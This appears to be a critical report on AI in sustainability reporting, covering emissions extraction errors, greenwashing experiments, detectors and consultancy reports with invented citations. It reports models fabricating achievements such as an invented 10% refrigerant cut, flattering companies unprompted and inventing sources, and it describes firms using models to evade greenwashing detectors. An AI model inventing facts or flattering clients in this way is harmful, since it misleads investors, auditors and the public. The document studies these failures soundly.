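Asking a model to work in steps, without training it, is less effective for copying numbers. In a *Scope3Trace* test, step-by-step instructions made GPT-4o better at sorting Scope 3 emissions into the right categories, but the share of reports it read without error fell from 72% to 67%. *Scope3Trace* found that a longer chain of steps gives the model more chances to miscopy a number.

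### The Munich dataset

To test such systems, researchers at LMU Munich and Germany's central bank built a set of verified emissions figures from a sample of 139 reports by 132 companies, many of them small (Beck, Steinberg and colleagues, 2025, *Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting*). A program picked out the pages of each report most likely to contain emissions totals, and GPT-4 extracted the figures for each scope and year.

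Two people without training in emissions accounting then checked the figures in each report against four rules. A figure had to cover the whole company, follow the scope definitions, be an absolute amount rather than a percentage, and be a total rather than a subtotal. If a report didn't specify the Scope 2 method, they recorded the figure as location-based. In 69 of the 139 reports, no figure met all four rules.

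The two checkers disagreed about, or asked for help with, at least one figure in 56 reports. Two pairs of specialists reviewed these reports independently. The pairs agreed on everything in 28 of them and differed on at least one point in the other 28, which all four specialists then met to settle. Specialists reading the same report therefore disagreed about something in one in five of all the reports.

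The first two checkers disagreed about individual figures much less often than about whole reports, because a single difference was enough to send a whole report to the next stage. In 97% of cases, the specialists accepted the value that one of the first two checkers had chosen. All the annotators had seen GPT-4's answers, and Beck and colleagues warn that this may have made them more likely to confirm its mistakes.

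The dataset paper doesn't give an overall error rate for GPT-4, but the same group later measured one for the newer GPT-4o. *ClimXtract* (Steinberg, Domenech Burin and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on 124 reports. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o extracted 603 values, of which 277 (46%) were wrong, and missed 86 of the 412 correct values (21%). It extracted every value correctly from only 9 reports, and correctly extracted nothing from another 54.

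When given a longer prompt that defined what to extract, and the tables in a cleaner format, the model missed only 11% of the correct values, but 61% of those it extracted were wrong. It ignored some of the instructions, such as by converting kilotonnes to tonnes when it should have copied the original unit.

Some of these errors are harmless. The test could count a figure as wrong even if the model had converted its unit correctly or found the same number on a different page. Others are real numbers that broke the dataset's strict rules. The 46% error rate is therefore higher than the share of invented or misleading figures, but a person would still have a lot to correct.

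### What human reviewers miss

Malte Schierholz, who coordinates the Munich project, warned in LMU Munich's *AI and climate change* (2025) that it is easy to trust a model's output fully and overlook frequent errors. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) shows which errors are easiest to overlook, based on an experiment with 2,784 people in the United States. Each participant saw ten emissions tables from company reports, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had written these figures themselves and based the errors on the kinds of mistakes GPT-4 had made on the Munich reports.

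Participants caught 82% of the suggestions with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of those that broke a rule about what counts, although the rules were on the screen. For one BlackBerry table, the suggestion was correct, but recognising this required understanding the difference between market-based and location-based emissions. Only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

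A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference. Requiring participants to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion made them reject fewer suggestions, including fewer wrong ones. Participants who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate.

The participants were paid online workers who spent about a minute on each table, and a company's accountants would probably do better. Still, the experiment suggests that a quick comparison with the source mainly catches copying errors. The steelmaker's European subtotal would match its source exactly, so the reviewer would have to notice that it was the wrong number to copy.

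### Tying each figure to a page

*Scope3Trace* is meant to make this checking easier by storing a page number and a verbatim quotation with every figure. The system uses a language model to find the relevant pages and work out the structure of their tables. Ordinary code then reads the numbers, converts the units, assigns the categories and checks each value against the text of the page. If a value fails the check, the system can send it back but can't change it, which prevents the model from replacing it with a guess.

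The researchers tested the system on 200 hand-annotated reports. The table shows the share of reports that each method read without error. All methods used GPT-4o.

| Method | Reports without errors |
|---|---|
| Full system | 96% |
| Full system without the check against the page | 78% |
| Full system without table reconstruction | 75% |
| GPT-4o with the whole PDF in one request | 72% |
| Retrieval system modelled on the Munich one | 71% |
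| AI agents that discuss the figures freely | 48–59% |

The free discussion did worse than a single request because the agents kept overwriting correct values. The full system made errors in eight reports. In five, it misread complicated tables, such as those with merged cells, and in three the text recognition had garbled a poor scan. In a further test on 30 companies that weren't in the dataset, it read 93% of reports correctly. Using GPT-4o mini instead lowered the main result to 91% but cut the cost from about 39 cents to 2 cents per report.

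The 72% for GPT-4o alone isn't comparable with its much lower results on the Munich reports, because the Munich researchers sampled many small companies, half of whose reports had no usable figure, and scored answers more strictly. *Scope3Trace* may therefore do worse on a random selection of suppliers. Some of its annotators also helped develop it, although two outsiders who relabelled 30 reports agreed closely with the original labels.

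Even at 96% accuracy, a company that used the system to read 1,000 suppliers' reports would get errors in about 40 of them. Checking that a figure appears on the page can't catch every error, because a subtotal or last year's figure can appear there too. The system relies on a language model to judge whether the figure is the right one.

The stored quotation at least lets a reviewer notice a possible error. One of the paper's sample records, for a building in Melbourne, gives 29.417 tonnes for both location-based and market-based Scope 2 emissions. In the quoted row, 29.417 appears next to "market-based", but 2,735 appears next to "location-based". The quotation is abridged, so the missing part may explain the discrepancy, but a reviewer would know which page to check.

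### Results with newer models

GPT-4o's results no longer represent what models can do. *EulerESG* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested five newer models on the reports of BMW, Dell, Procter & Gamble and the Australian bank Macquarie. The models filled in tables of the metrics in an industry disclosure standard, including whether the company had disclosed each one. GPT-5 got 95% of them right, Gemini 2.5 Flash 94%, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 93%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 91%. By comparison, a system using the older GPT-4 correctly extracted 76.9% of the data from Hong Kong companies' reports, according to *ESGLens* (2026).

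Four companies are a small sample, and the averages hide large differences between them. All five models were almost perfect on Procter & Gamble and Macquarie, but they got only 74–84% right on BMW. The researchers also tested each company against three industries, some of which fit poorly, such as e-commerce for Procter & Gamble. For the poorly fitting industries, many of the right answers were presumably "not disclosed", which is easier to get right than a number from a complicated table.

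## Experiments on greenwashing by language models

Greenwashing, for which regulators can fine companies, often misleads readers without any false numbers. A report can describe a target as though the company had already met it, or mention a rise in emissions only after three pages about tree planting. Language models write this kind of prose easily, and two experiments have examined how they do it. In one, researchers told a model to greenwash real companies' answers to CDP. In the other, students had ChatGPT write for an imaginary forestry company, and other students judged the results.

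### Rewriting companies' answers to CDP

CDP's yearly questionnaire asks companies about their emissions targets and progress towards them. Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging It, Washing It*, used the 2022 answers of about 1,400 European companies, 147 of which were on CDP's "A List" of environmental leaders. They randomly picked 100 companies that were not on the list and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rewrite each company's answer under three sets of instructions.

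The prompt told the model that the company wanted to be on the A List. It instructed the model to make the answer clearer, more specific and more complete, to highlight "tangible actions and measurable progress", and to greenwash the answer with terms that would make the company seem more environmentally driven. The first set of instructions contained only these requests. The second also banned turning planned actions into completed ones or targets into results. The third added to the second an instruction to preserve the word count.

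One company had written, in broken English, that it aimed to use 25% less refrigerant gas in its cooler to reduce its Scope 2 emissions. With the ban and the fixed length, the model corrected the grammar and called the target "strategically set". With the ban alone, it added that the company was implementing advanced energy-efficient technologies and was dedicated to environmental stewardship. With no limits, it also wrote that the company had already cut its refrigerant use by 10%, although the original answer reports no reduction.

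The original also probably contained a mistake, because it put refrigerant leaks in Scope 2, and leaks from a company's own equipment belong in Scope 1. All three rewritten versions repeated the error in better English. The clumsy original might have led a reader to ask what the company meant, but the rewritten versions sound as if an expert wrote them.

### From better grammar to invented achievements

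Chuang and colleagues sorted the model's changes into five types. The table applies them to an invented sentence, "We plan to replace 40 of our 200 diesel vans with electric ones by 2028."

| Type of change | Example | Could a reader disprove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and wording | "By 2028, we plan to replace 40 of our 200 diesel vans with electric ones." | Nothing new to disprove |
| Stronger wording | "We are strongly committed to replacing 40 of our 200 diesel vans…" | No |
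| Buzzwords | "…ensuring a greener future for our communities." | No |
| Vague plans | "…supported by advanced charging solutions." | Hardly |
| False information | "We have replaced 40 of our 200 diesel vans." | Yes, by counting the vans |

Better grammar is harmless, and it helps companies outside English-speaking countries most. Stronger wording, buzzwords and vague plans make a company look better without giving an auditor anything to test. An invented achievement can change the emissions account itself. If each diesel van emits 5 tonnes of CO2 a year from its exhaust, a company that published the last sentence in the table would be claiming a cut of 200 tonnes that hasn't happened.

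When the instructions included both the ban and the fixed length, the researchers saw only better grammar and stronger wording, while the ban alone also led to buzzwords and vague plans. But they report that several answers written under the ban contained fabricated claims, especially percentage cuts and descriptions of actions. They didn't count these, so the experiment doesn't show how often the ban failed.

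The ban covered only plans and targets that the company had reported, so it didn't forbid the model to make up a new action, such as the advanced technologies in the refrigerant example. The rest of the prompt encouraged invention by asking for measurable progress. If a company hadn't reported any, the model could highlight progress only by making it up.

Even under the strictest instructions, the model in several cases replaced useful information with platitudes or turned a clear description into dense jargon. When the word count is fixed, every added phrase takes the place of other content, so an answer can become less informative without containing anything false.

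### How small gains closed most of the gap

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini judge the original and rewritten answers in two ways. First, it rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. An answer with a 70% chance of a 3 and a 30% chance of a 4 scored 3.3. Second, the model compared each answer with a random selection of others and picked the better one each time. The second score is the expected percentage of wins, so an average answer gets about 50.

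The table also shows how far the answers were from those of the A-List companies. This distance is the average number of points the scores in one group would have to move to match the distribution in the other. The table gives it in points, converted from the fractions of each scale that Chuang and colleagues report.

| Version of the 100 answers | Rating, 1 to 5 | Distance from A List | Wins, out of 100 | Distance from A List |
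|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.96 | 0.7 | 48.2 | 24 |
| Ban and fixed length | 3.20 | 0.4 | 50.8 | 18 |
| Ban only | 3.52 | 0.1 | 58.7 | 11 |
| No limits | 3.59 | 0.1 | 61.8 | 8 |

Rewriting without limits raised ratings by 0.63 points on a five-point scale, which closed almost the whole gap with the A-List companies. Most answers scored 3 or 4, so those companies were only about 0.7 points ahead to begin with. Rewriting under the ban still closed about four fifths of the gap, and adding the fixed length reduced this to about a third. When answers were judged by the comparison method, rewriting closed less of the gap because the A-List companies started further ahead.

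The weakest answers gained the most, up to about 2 points, while most rewritten answers reached only about 4. Greenwashing therefore helped the companies with the least to report, which makes such scores less useful to investors trying to tell the two groups apart. Even before the rewriting, the scores were only a rough guide. If the two groups had been the same size, the best cut-off rating would have sorted about 72% of the companies correctly, compared with 50% by chance. This is partly because the benchmark, CDP's A List, also depends on dozens of questions that the judge didn't see.

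Chuang and colleagues conclude that the judge is fairly robust as long as the greenwashed text contains no invented facts. They base this on the answers with both limits, whose average rose by only 0.24 points in the ratings and 2.6 in the comparisons. This conclusion seems generous, because a third of the gap in ratings disappeared even though little more than the wording was supposed to change.

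The researchers also checked whether the judge preferred long answers. Each 10% increase in length was associated with a gain of about 0.125 points. But when they doubled the length of the original answers by repeating them word for word, most scores fell, so they inferred that the added content, not the length, had raised the scores. This test rules out a judge that rewards word count alone, but because repetition is an obvious defect, it doesn't rule out one that rewards less obvious padding, such as a paragraph of new buzzwords.

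The size of the gains also depends on the judge. GPT-4o-mini both rewrote the answers and scored them, and a model is likely to rate text like its own highly. No experts rated the rewritten answers, and CDP has its own detailed scoring method for each question. The experiment shows that GPT-4o-mini can rewrite answers so that it scores them higher, but not that the rewriting would get a company onto the A List.

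More importantly, the prompt asked for greenwashing, and the researchers ran no version without that instruction. Most of the remaining prompt is close to what an honest sustainability manager might type. The result would be much more worrying if that part alone had produced the invented 10%, but we can't tell from this experiment whether it would have.

### Students' statements for a forestry company

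*Greenwashed AI reports were judged as credible* (White, June 2026) describes an experiment by Ruth Dimes and Charl de Villiers of the University of Auckland's business school. Postgraduate students used ChatGPT to write a chief executive's statement to shareholders for an imaginary forestry company in Hawke's Bay, New Zealand. The task did not call for greenwashing. Dimes shuffled these statements together with three real corporate reports and gave them to other students, who didn't know which were which. These students rated each text on questions such as how credible it was and whether they would invest in the company.

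The students preferred ChatGPT's texts, although they had studied sustainability reporting and knew what greenwashing was. Dimes and de Villiers also ran the texts through a greenwashing detection tool, which rated ChatGPT's as more greenwashed than the real ones. Texts that students had edited did no better than unedited ChatGPT texts.

*The Impact of Generative AI on the Perpetuation and Detection of Greenwashing*, a paper in *Business Strategy and the Environment*, evidently describes the same experiment. According to its abstract, participants found AI-generated disclosures more positive and more credible than real ones and did little to reduce the greenwashing. Neither the abstract nor White's article gives the number of students or how much the ratings differed. With only three real reports for comparison, one unusually dull report could have had a large effect.

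A bigger problem is that the company was imaginary, so it had no accidents or missed targets for ChatGPT to leave out. De Villiers told White that the real reports "had to admit to certain issues", while the made-up ones didn't. The students may therefore have preferred a company without problems, whoever wrote about it. The detection tool could only measure tone, because an imaginary company has no real conduct to compare with its claims.

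In a fairer test, researchers would give ChatGPT the favorable and unfavorable facts behind one of the real reports and check which ones it left out.

The finding about editing is also weaker than it looks. The assignment told students to keep prompting ChatGPT to improve the text, but according to de Villiers they mostly took the first output with little further work. White concludes that human intervention can hardly reduce the problem, but the experiment only shows that very light editing made no difference when the editors had no facts about the company to draw on. A sustainability manager who knows that emissions rose last year could do much more.

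The raters also had nothing at stake. Dimes accepts that an investor with real money might judge differently, but argues that a master's student specialising in this subject is close to a working sustainability analyst. A survey experiment by Fabisik and Rink, *Objective vs. Perceived Corporate Greenness*, gives her view some support. Their participants could tell greener companies from browner ones but overestimated how green the browner ones were, and the finance professionals and sustainability experts among them made the same mistake. The experiment concerned sustainability information in general, not text written by AI.

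A German experiment had a different result. Brune and Hinsberger (2026), in *How Stakeholders Perceive Generative AI in Sustainability Reports*, showed reports with different levels of AI involvement to 96 people online. Participants rated reports written jointly by people and AI as credible as human-written ones, and fully automated reports as significantly less credible. The Auckland students rated the texts blind, but it is unclear from the abstract whether the German participants knew how much AI had contributed. If they did, they may have given the automated reports lower ratings because of the label and not the text. Either way, the claim that readers prefer AI-written reports rests on one experiment with an unfavourable comparison, and a second experiment didn't find that preference.

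### Why models may lean towards praise

Dimes and de Villiers had predicted the Auckland result. In a paper accepted in 2023, they and Matteo Molinari argued that greenwashing is so common that ChatGPT's training data presumably contain a lot of it, and that the model may reproduce both its content and its style (de Villiers, Dimes and Molinari, 2024, *How will AI text generation and processing impact sustainability reporting?*).

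There is plenty of greenwashing for language models to learn from. *Corporate Greenwashing Detection in Text* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 check of 247 businesses by the Australian consumer regulator, which found misleading environmental claims at 57% of them, and an international check of about 500 websites, which found such claims on 40%. The Climate Social Science Network's *Environmental claims, climate promises, and 'greenwashing' by meat and dairy companies* (2026) classed 98% of these companies' recent environmental claims as greenwashing. Trellis' *More fluff in sustainability reports, study finds* describes a University of Chicago study of more than 2,000 reports, in which fluff increased and the share of quantitative statements fell.

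De Villiers and colleagues illustrated their argument by asking ChatGPT for a 500-word chief executive's report for a fictional energy company, with figures and a reference to initiatives such as the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which sets sustainability reporting standards. The report was almost entirely positive and said the company had been recognised as a "GRI-checked organisation", a status that doesn't exist. GRI once checked how fully companies' reports applied its older guidelines, and companies could print "GRI checked" on those reports, so the model may have picked up the phrase from old reports and applied it to the company rather than its report.

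For comparison, the researchers used the chief executive's letter from BP's 2021 sustainability report. The letter contained both good and bad news. The comparison has the same flaw as the later experiment, because BP was reporting on a real year, whereas ChatGPT had no facts to work from and could only provide the requested figures by making them up.

In 2023 the researchers were more optimistic about editing than they are now, expecting that company data, better prompts and human editing could make ChatGPT's text indistinguishable from BP's. The Auckland students' editing didn't achieve this, but they edited very little and had no company data, so the earlier expectation may still be right.

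Models may greenwash because they learned from greenwashed reports, but they may also do so because developers train them to be helpful. A model may write a favorable answer to please a user who wants one for a customer. Cleaner training text would help if the training text is the cause, but if helpfulness is the cause, a model trained only on honest reports might still flatter the company it is writing for. Neither experiment distinguishes between these two explanations.

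Trellis' opinion piece *Algorithmic greenwashing* describes both causes. It comes from a team that worked with the United Nations Global Compact, a sustainability initiative for companies. The team built an AI agent to guide companies through more than 1,000 resources on nature and biodiversity, and tested it on public data from real companies. One test user was "James", a composite character who runs operations at a Kenyan food processor. A major customer has sent him a biodiversity questionnaire and hinted that suppliers who can't answer it may lose their contracts.

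The agent immediately drafted answers in the usual corporate language, without asking James what data his company had. His customer couldn't have told these answers apart from real progress. In other tests, also without being told to greenwash, the agent repeatedly presented companies' actions as favourably as possible, and it invented resources that didn't exist.

The team changed the design instead of relying on the model to be more honest. The agent now asks five or six questions, on topics such as sector, location and budget, to narrow the resources to between 30 and 50 before it writes anything. It is no longer allowed to tell a company whether it meets a reporting standard, so it can't say that a company is "on track". The article gives no error counts from before or after the change, and it concerns biodiversity questionnaires, not emissions reports. But companies often face the situation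 it describes, in which a supplier worried about a customer's question can turn to an AI tool for help.

### What companies do differently

When companies use a model for disclosures, an employee normally gives it real figures and asks for a draft, as at the company BSR described, where specialists supply the information. Colleagues then edit the draft, lawyers may read it, and a senior manager signs it. Neither experiment reproduced this process. The CDP experiment used real companies, but its prompt asked for greenwashing. The Auckland experiment set an ordinary task without using a real company.

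Chuang and colleagues expect a careful reader or auditor to catch invented percentages, and they point out that company officers must sign off the answers to CDP. These checks would probably keep some of the model's false achievements from being published. They are less effective against buzzwords and vague plans, because a reviewer checking facts would find nothing to mark as wrong. Several people could review the refrigerant answer and leave in "advanced energy-efficient technologies", each assuming that the engineers had supplied the phrase.

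The experiments also don't show whether companies greenwash more with AI than without it. Communications departments wrote in this style long before 2022, so AI-generated text should be compared with what they would have written themselves. A model could make reports more honest if its user asked it to list every missed target first. But AI probably makes polished text cheaper to produce. A small supplier that used to send two clumsy lines about its cooler, which at least showed how little it was doing, can now send a page of polished prose for almost nothing.

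### Whether AI can detect greenwashing

Investors, regulators and auditors could use models to read these reports, and companies could use models to find misleading passages before publication. Calamai and colleagues reviewed 61 works on detecting greenwashing in text and found no dataset with labelled examples of both greenwashing and honest text. Without such a dataset, nobody can properly train a detector or measure how often it is right. Researchers had built programs for narrower tasks, such as finding vague language or environmental claims. These programs can flag suspicious passages, but vague language isn't necessarily misleading.

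*Evaluating Multimodal AI for Greenwashing Detection* (2025) tested ChatGPT 5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 20 sustainability reports from Polish companies. The prompt told each model to act as an auditor and give scores from 0 (authentic) to 10 (severe greenwashing). It listed warning signs such as misleading charts, unrelated nature photographs, missing comparisons between years and prominent claims without verification. The researchers compared the scores with a national ranking of companies' environmental, social and governance performance, run by Koźmiński University with the consultancy Deloitte.

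The three models gave similar average scores, between 4.75 and 5.20, but to different companies. The table shows four of the five largest disagreements.

| Company | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amica | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Bogdanka | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Ergo Hestia | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| CD Projekt | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters. It is 1 if they agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more than by chance, and researchers usually want at least 0.67. The models' alpha was 0.021, so different models would produce different lists of the worst greenwashers. Each model apparently scored each report only once, so some of the disagreement could be random variation that would also appear between repeated scores from the same model.

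ChatGPT gave higher greenwashing scores to companies with higher rankings (a correlation of 0.50), although the researchers had expected poor performers to score higher. It gave its highest environmental greenwashing score, 8 out of 10, to Coca-Cola HBC, a bottler with a perfect environmental ranking. Gemini's scores showed a weaker trend in the same direction that could be due to chance, and Claude's showed no relationship to ranking. The researchers attribute the pattern to the models mistaking professional presentation for deception, since the best performers also tend to publish the most sophisticated reports.

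That explanation is plausible but unproven. With 20 reports, the true correlation for ChatGPT could be from about 0.07 to 0.77. The best-ranked companies may also embellish more, as the study acknowledges, in which case ChatGPT would be right. The ranking may also partly reward good reporting. The prompt concerned visual greenwashing in published company reports, so the study doesn't test whether a model can recognise greenwashing that a model wrote.

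Together with the CDP experiment, though, it suggests a common weakness, since both models' scores may have depended more on presentation than on the company's performance. GPT-4o-mini gave higher marks to text it had polished when asked which answers were best, and ChatGPT seems to have given polished reports higher greenwashing scores when asked which were deceptive.

A study of 38 large German companies, published by the business school ESCP, had more favourable results. AI-generated greenwashing scores correlated strongly with independent ratings of the companies' environmental, social and governance risks. But these ratings don't measure greenwashing, and a model that has learned which companies have a bad reputation could produce such a correlation without reading the reports critically.

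Specialised detectors may do better than a general chatbot. Braun, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Language Models for Robust Greenwashing Detection*, found that existing detectors tend to rely on surface patterns that carry over poorly to new kinds of text. They trained a model to rank statements from concrete actions to ambiguous claims, and it held up better than standard methods on categories it hadn't seen. *Greenwashing Detection with Causal Explanation* describes a new dataset of 975 corporate reports and warns that existing detectors often fail on text deliberately altered to evade them.

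Ranking statements by how concrete they are would help with buzzwords and vague plans, but not with the invented 10%. It might even reward that claim, because a percentage cut is about as concrete as a sentence can be. No detector can tell from the text alone whether "We have cut our refrigerant use by 10%" is true. It needs the refrigerant purchase records, or at least an earlier report that contradicts the claim. A newer design, *An LLM-based agentic system for greenwashing detection* (2026), uses models that can search the web, which should at least let them look for such contradictions.

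The company itself can check the draft much more easily, because it has the facts it gave the model. Someone can list every action and number in the draft and look for each one in the source material. A model can help but shouldn't do the check alone, because GPT-4o often misjudged its own answers in the test by Sun and colleagues. In the refrigerant example, the check would take a minute, since the original has two sentences and neither mentions a 10% cut or any new technology.

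Companies could also test a passage against a published detector and rewrite it until its greenwashing score fell. The easiest way would be to delete the buzzwords and keep the false claim of achievement. Chuang and colleagues warn of an arms race in which companies use models to evade the models that score them.

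## Consultancy reports withdrawn over invented citations

Outsiders found invented references or false claims in reports that Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC published in 2025 and 2026. These "Big Four" firms are the world's largest accounting firms and among its largest consultancies, and they advise companies on sustainability reporting. The case closest to emissions reporting came from a university.

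| Publisher and subject | Published | Exposed | Response | Did the publisher or author confirm AI use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, welfare (Australia) | July 2025 | By October 2025 | Corrected the report, refunded part of the fee | Yes |
| Deloitte, health care (Canada) | May 2025 | November 2025 | Corrected citations | Yes, for some citations |
| EY Canada, loyalty schemes | Late 2025 | May 2026 | Withdrew the report | No |
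| KPMG, AI agents | October 2025 | June 2026 | Withdrew the report | No |
| PwC Middle East, four reports | 2024–2026 | July 2026 | Updated some citations | No |
| University of Hawaiʻi, electricity | June 2026 | July 2026 | Author withdrew the report to revise it | Yes |

### Deloitte's reports for two governments

The Australian government paid Deloitte about US$290,000 for a 237-page study on welfare. The study contained references to nonexistent academic papers and an invented quotation from a court judgment (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). A University of Sydney academic noticed the problem when he came across a book supposedly by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor, and knew she hadn't written it. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and checking citations, later judged 19 of the 141 citations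 to be invented. Deloitte refunded A$98,000 and disclosed in a revised version that it had used a generative AI system.

The Canadian report, on health care, was 526 pages long and cost the province of Newfoundland and Labrador nearly $1.6 million. About six months after its release, the Independent, a local news outlet, found that Deloitte had drawn conclusions about cost-effectiveness from papers that don't exist. Some of the supposed co-authors said they had never worked together. Deloitte replied that it had used AI only to support "a small number of research citations" and that the corrections didn't affect its findings.

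Deloitte made the same defence in Australia. It may be true, but a conclusion that still holds without its sources needs some other support, and readers can't tell what that is.

In both countries, people exposed the errors because they knew the researchers or their work. Few people know emission factors that well. A steel mill might recognise a wrong factor for its own steel, but it never sees the customer's calculation.

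### EY's loyalty report and KPMG's case studies

GPTZero has since built a program to scan consultancies' public reports for suspicious references and published the results in a series of investigations. Its *Chasing the Hallucinations* begins with EY Canada's report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes. EY wrote in one place that all the world's loyalty points were worth $200 billion and that 30–50% of them went unused, but in another that the unused points alone were worth $200 billion. It cited a Forbes article for the first valuation and a McKinsey report for the second, but GPTZero could find neither source.

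According to Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'*, GPTZero counted 16 of the 27 sources in the EY report as fabricated, misattributed or linked to broken pages. That count may be too high, because in several cases the main evidence is a dead link, and GPTZero notes that one of the articles may have been removed. Its later investigations use a definition that excludes dead links. EY removed the report after about half a year and said it was unconnected to any client work.

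KPMG withdrew its report on AI agents after about eight months. GPTZero found that only 5 of its 45 citations pointed accurately to a real source. Another 12 were too vague to trace, and the remaining 28 probably referred to real sources but had a wrong title, author or date. For example, "Sustainability and Multimodal Mobility at SBB" probably refers to a page on the Swiss Federal Railways website called "Multimodal mobility".

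The false claims were more serious than the garbled titles. KPMG wrote that the Swiss railway had AI agents that help passengers plan trips based partly on carbon impact. A spokesperson called this "not accurate", according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*, and the bank UBS called the passage about its own AI "factually incorrect". The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* says that Britain's National Health Service and Transport for London also disputed KPMG's claims about them. KPMG withdrew the report and said it expects staff to check AI output against independent sources.

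GPTZero also compared KPMG's claims with the 33 sources it could trace. It judged that 12 supported the claim, 7 partly supported it and 14 did not. One of the 14 was a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway company, which KPMG cited as evidence that the company uses AI agents, although the release doesn't mention AI. A program that only checks whether a source exists would have passed most of these references. GPTZero chose this one report because it looked bad, so the count gives no general rate, but it shows that real sources that don't support the claim can be as common as invented ones.

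### PwC's reports on the Middle East

GPTZero examined four PwC Middle East reports. One promotes a way of collecting citizens' feedback, one promotes AI agents, and two are about electric vehicles in the Gulf states. None concerns sustainability reporting, and no Big Four case comes closer to the subject of emissions than the two electric vehicle reports.

Only four citations in the four reports met GPTZero's definition of an invented one. One was to a journal article on electric vehicles and air quality in Riyadh. It listed authors, a volume and page numbers, but GPTZero found no trace of the article. Many other cited sources were real but didn't contain the claim attributed to them. PwC cited the International Energy Agency for 13 million public charging points in China, but the agency's figure is 3.58 million. GPTZero thinks a model confused charging points with electric cars, and says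 13 million is the total number of electric cars sold in China since 2010. That can't be right, because buyers there bought about 11 million in 2024 alone.

The worst claim was that the governments of Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia use a PwC system called Citizen Pulse. GPTZero found no public evidence of this except some PwC surveys in Australia with the same name. The oldest of the four reports dates from October 2024, so it went uncorrected for about 21 months. The Decoder reports that PwC said it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations", so it seems to have corrected the reports instead of withdrawing them.

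### The Hawaiian electricity report

On 29 June 2026 the University of Hawaiʻi Economic Research Organization (UHERO) published a report by the economist Michael Roberts and the doctoral student Ethan Hartley. They argued that the island of Oʻahu does not need a proposed gas plant or any other new power plant, because large solar farms would be cheaper. The local utility, Hawaiian Electric, noticed that the report's solar price of 8 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour dated from 2018. The current price is 21 to 23 cents, according to Civil Beat (2026).

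Roberts introduced the AI error when he published a correction. In it, he wrote that contract prices for solar power with storage on the US mainland had been "flat to falling" between 2018 and 2024, when they had doubled. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *UHERO fellow admits error in energy report came from AI* (2026) reports that an AI assistant had wrongly summarised a study by Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory. "It looked right to me," Roberts said, and he hadn't checked it.

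The sentence mattered because Roberts and Hartley blamed Hawaii's higher prices largely on local costs such as permits, which reforms could reduce. That explanation would be plausible if mainland prices had stayed flat, but if they doubled, much of the increase probably has causes that no Hawaiian reform can remove. An error that supports the author's case is easy to miss, and Roberts later acknowledged that some of the report's other errors had also made the gas plant look worse than the corrected data do.

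Roberts withdrew the report on 7 July, after the false sentence had been public for about a week. The University of Hawaiʻi's *Faculty author temporarily withdraws UHERO report on Hawaiʻi's electricity future* (2026), issued that day, says that he intends to correct and republish the report, that the findings are the authors' own, and that UHERO is reviewing its publication standards. UHERO doesn't always send such reports to peer reviewers. Roberts still thinks solar power is the cheapest option.

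The Hawaii State Energy Office's *Review of the Hartley/Roberts Report, Hawaiʻi’s Electricity Future* (2026) points out that the report also wrongly described H-Power, a plant that burns waste, as "zero carbon". The plant emitted 378,136 tons of CO2e in 2023, according to federal data. The review says the authors didn't publish enough of their calculations to support their claim that the gas plant would raise the power sector's cumulative emissions by about 34%.

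Nobody has attributed either problem to AI, and a person could easily assume that a plant counted as renewable emits nothing. The energy office is part of the administration of Governor Josh Green, who supports the gas plant, so it isn't a neutral critic. According to the Hawaii House Democrats, a spreadsheet error in the office's own study of gas left out the cost of the fuel. Nobody has linked that error to AI either, and it distorted the comparison at least as badly as the AI assistant's sentence did.

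### A missing source and a guess about AI

Anyone can check whether a reference exists. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, makes this point in Fortune (2026), where he distinguishes searching for a cited paper from guessing whether a machine wrote a text. GPTZero says its citation checker is over 99% accurate. But according to its notes on the method, the checker misses about 1 in 100 flawed citations and wrongly flags a larger share of good ones, because it flags anything it can't confirm online.

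The difference matters when most references are real. Suppose a sustainability report has 500 references, 10 of them invented, and the checker catches all 10 but also flags 5% of the 490 real ones (a hypothetical rate). About 25 of its roughly 35 warnings would then be false. A person has to review the warnings, and GPTZero says its staff did so in these investigations.

A detector's score for AI-written text can't be checked against a source. GPTZero put the chance that PwC's Citizen Pulse report was entirely AI-generated at 84%, and at 100% without the references and other end matter. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that any statement in the report is false, and a person could have written false statements without AI. GPTZero sells both the detector and the citation checker, and ends its investigations by advertising the citation checker, so it gains from alarming results. But the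 Financial Times verified the errors in the KPMG and PwC reports, and the organisations that KPMG described had no reason to help GPTZero.

Traces of AI use in a report are better evidence than a score, but they don't necessarily show that AI wrote the text. One web address in a PwC report on electric vehicles contained the tag "utm_source=chatgpt.com", which ChatGPT adds to links. Somebody evidently found that page through ChatGPT, but the tag doesn't show who wrote the sentence that cites the page.

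The consultancy Accenture disputes the cause of its errors. Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) reports that GPTZero flagged 15 of 89 citations in a paper on agriculture that Accenture had published with IE University. The other 16 were in two papers by Accenture researchers that the firm hadn't officially published. Accenture said its review had found "human error" and no evidence of AI, but declined to explain how it reached that conclusion. Readers of the agriculture paper are misled whatever the cause, but the Deloitte and Hawaii cases are the strongest evidence on whether AI makes reports worse, because the people responsible confirmed using it.

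### How a false statement gains a real source

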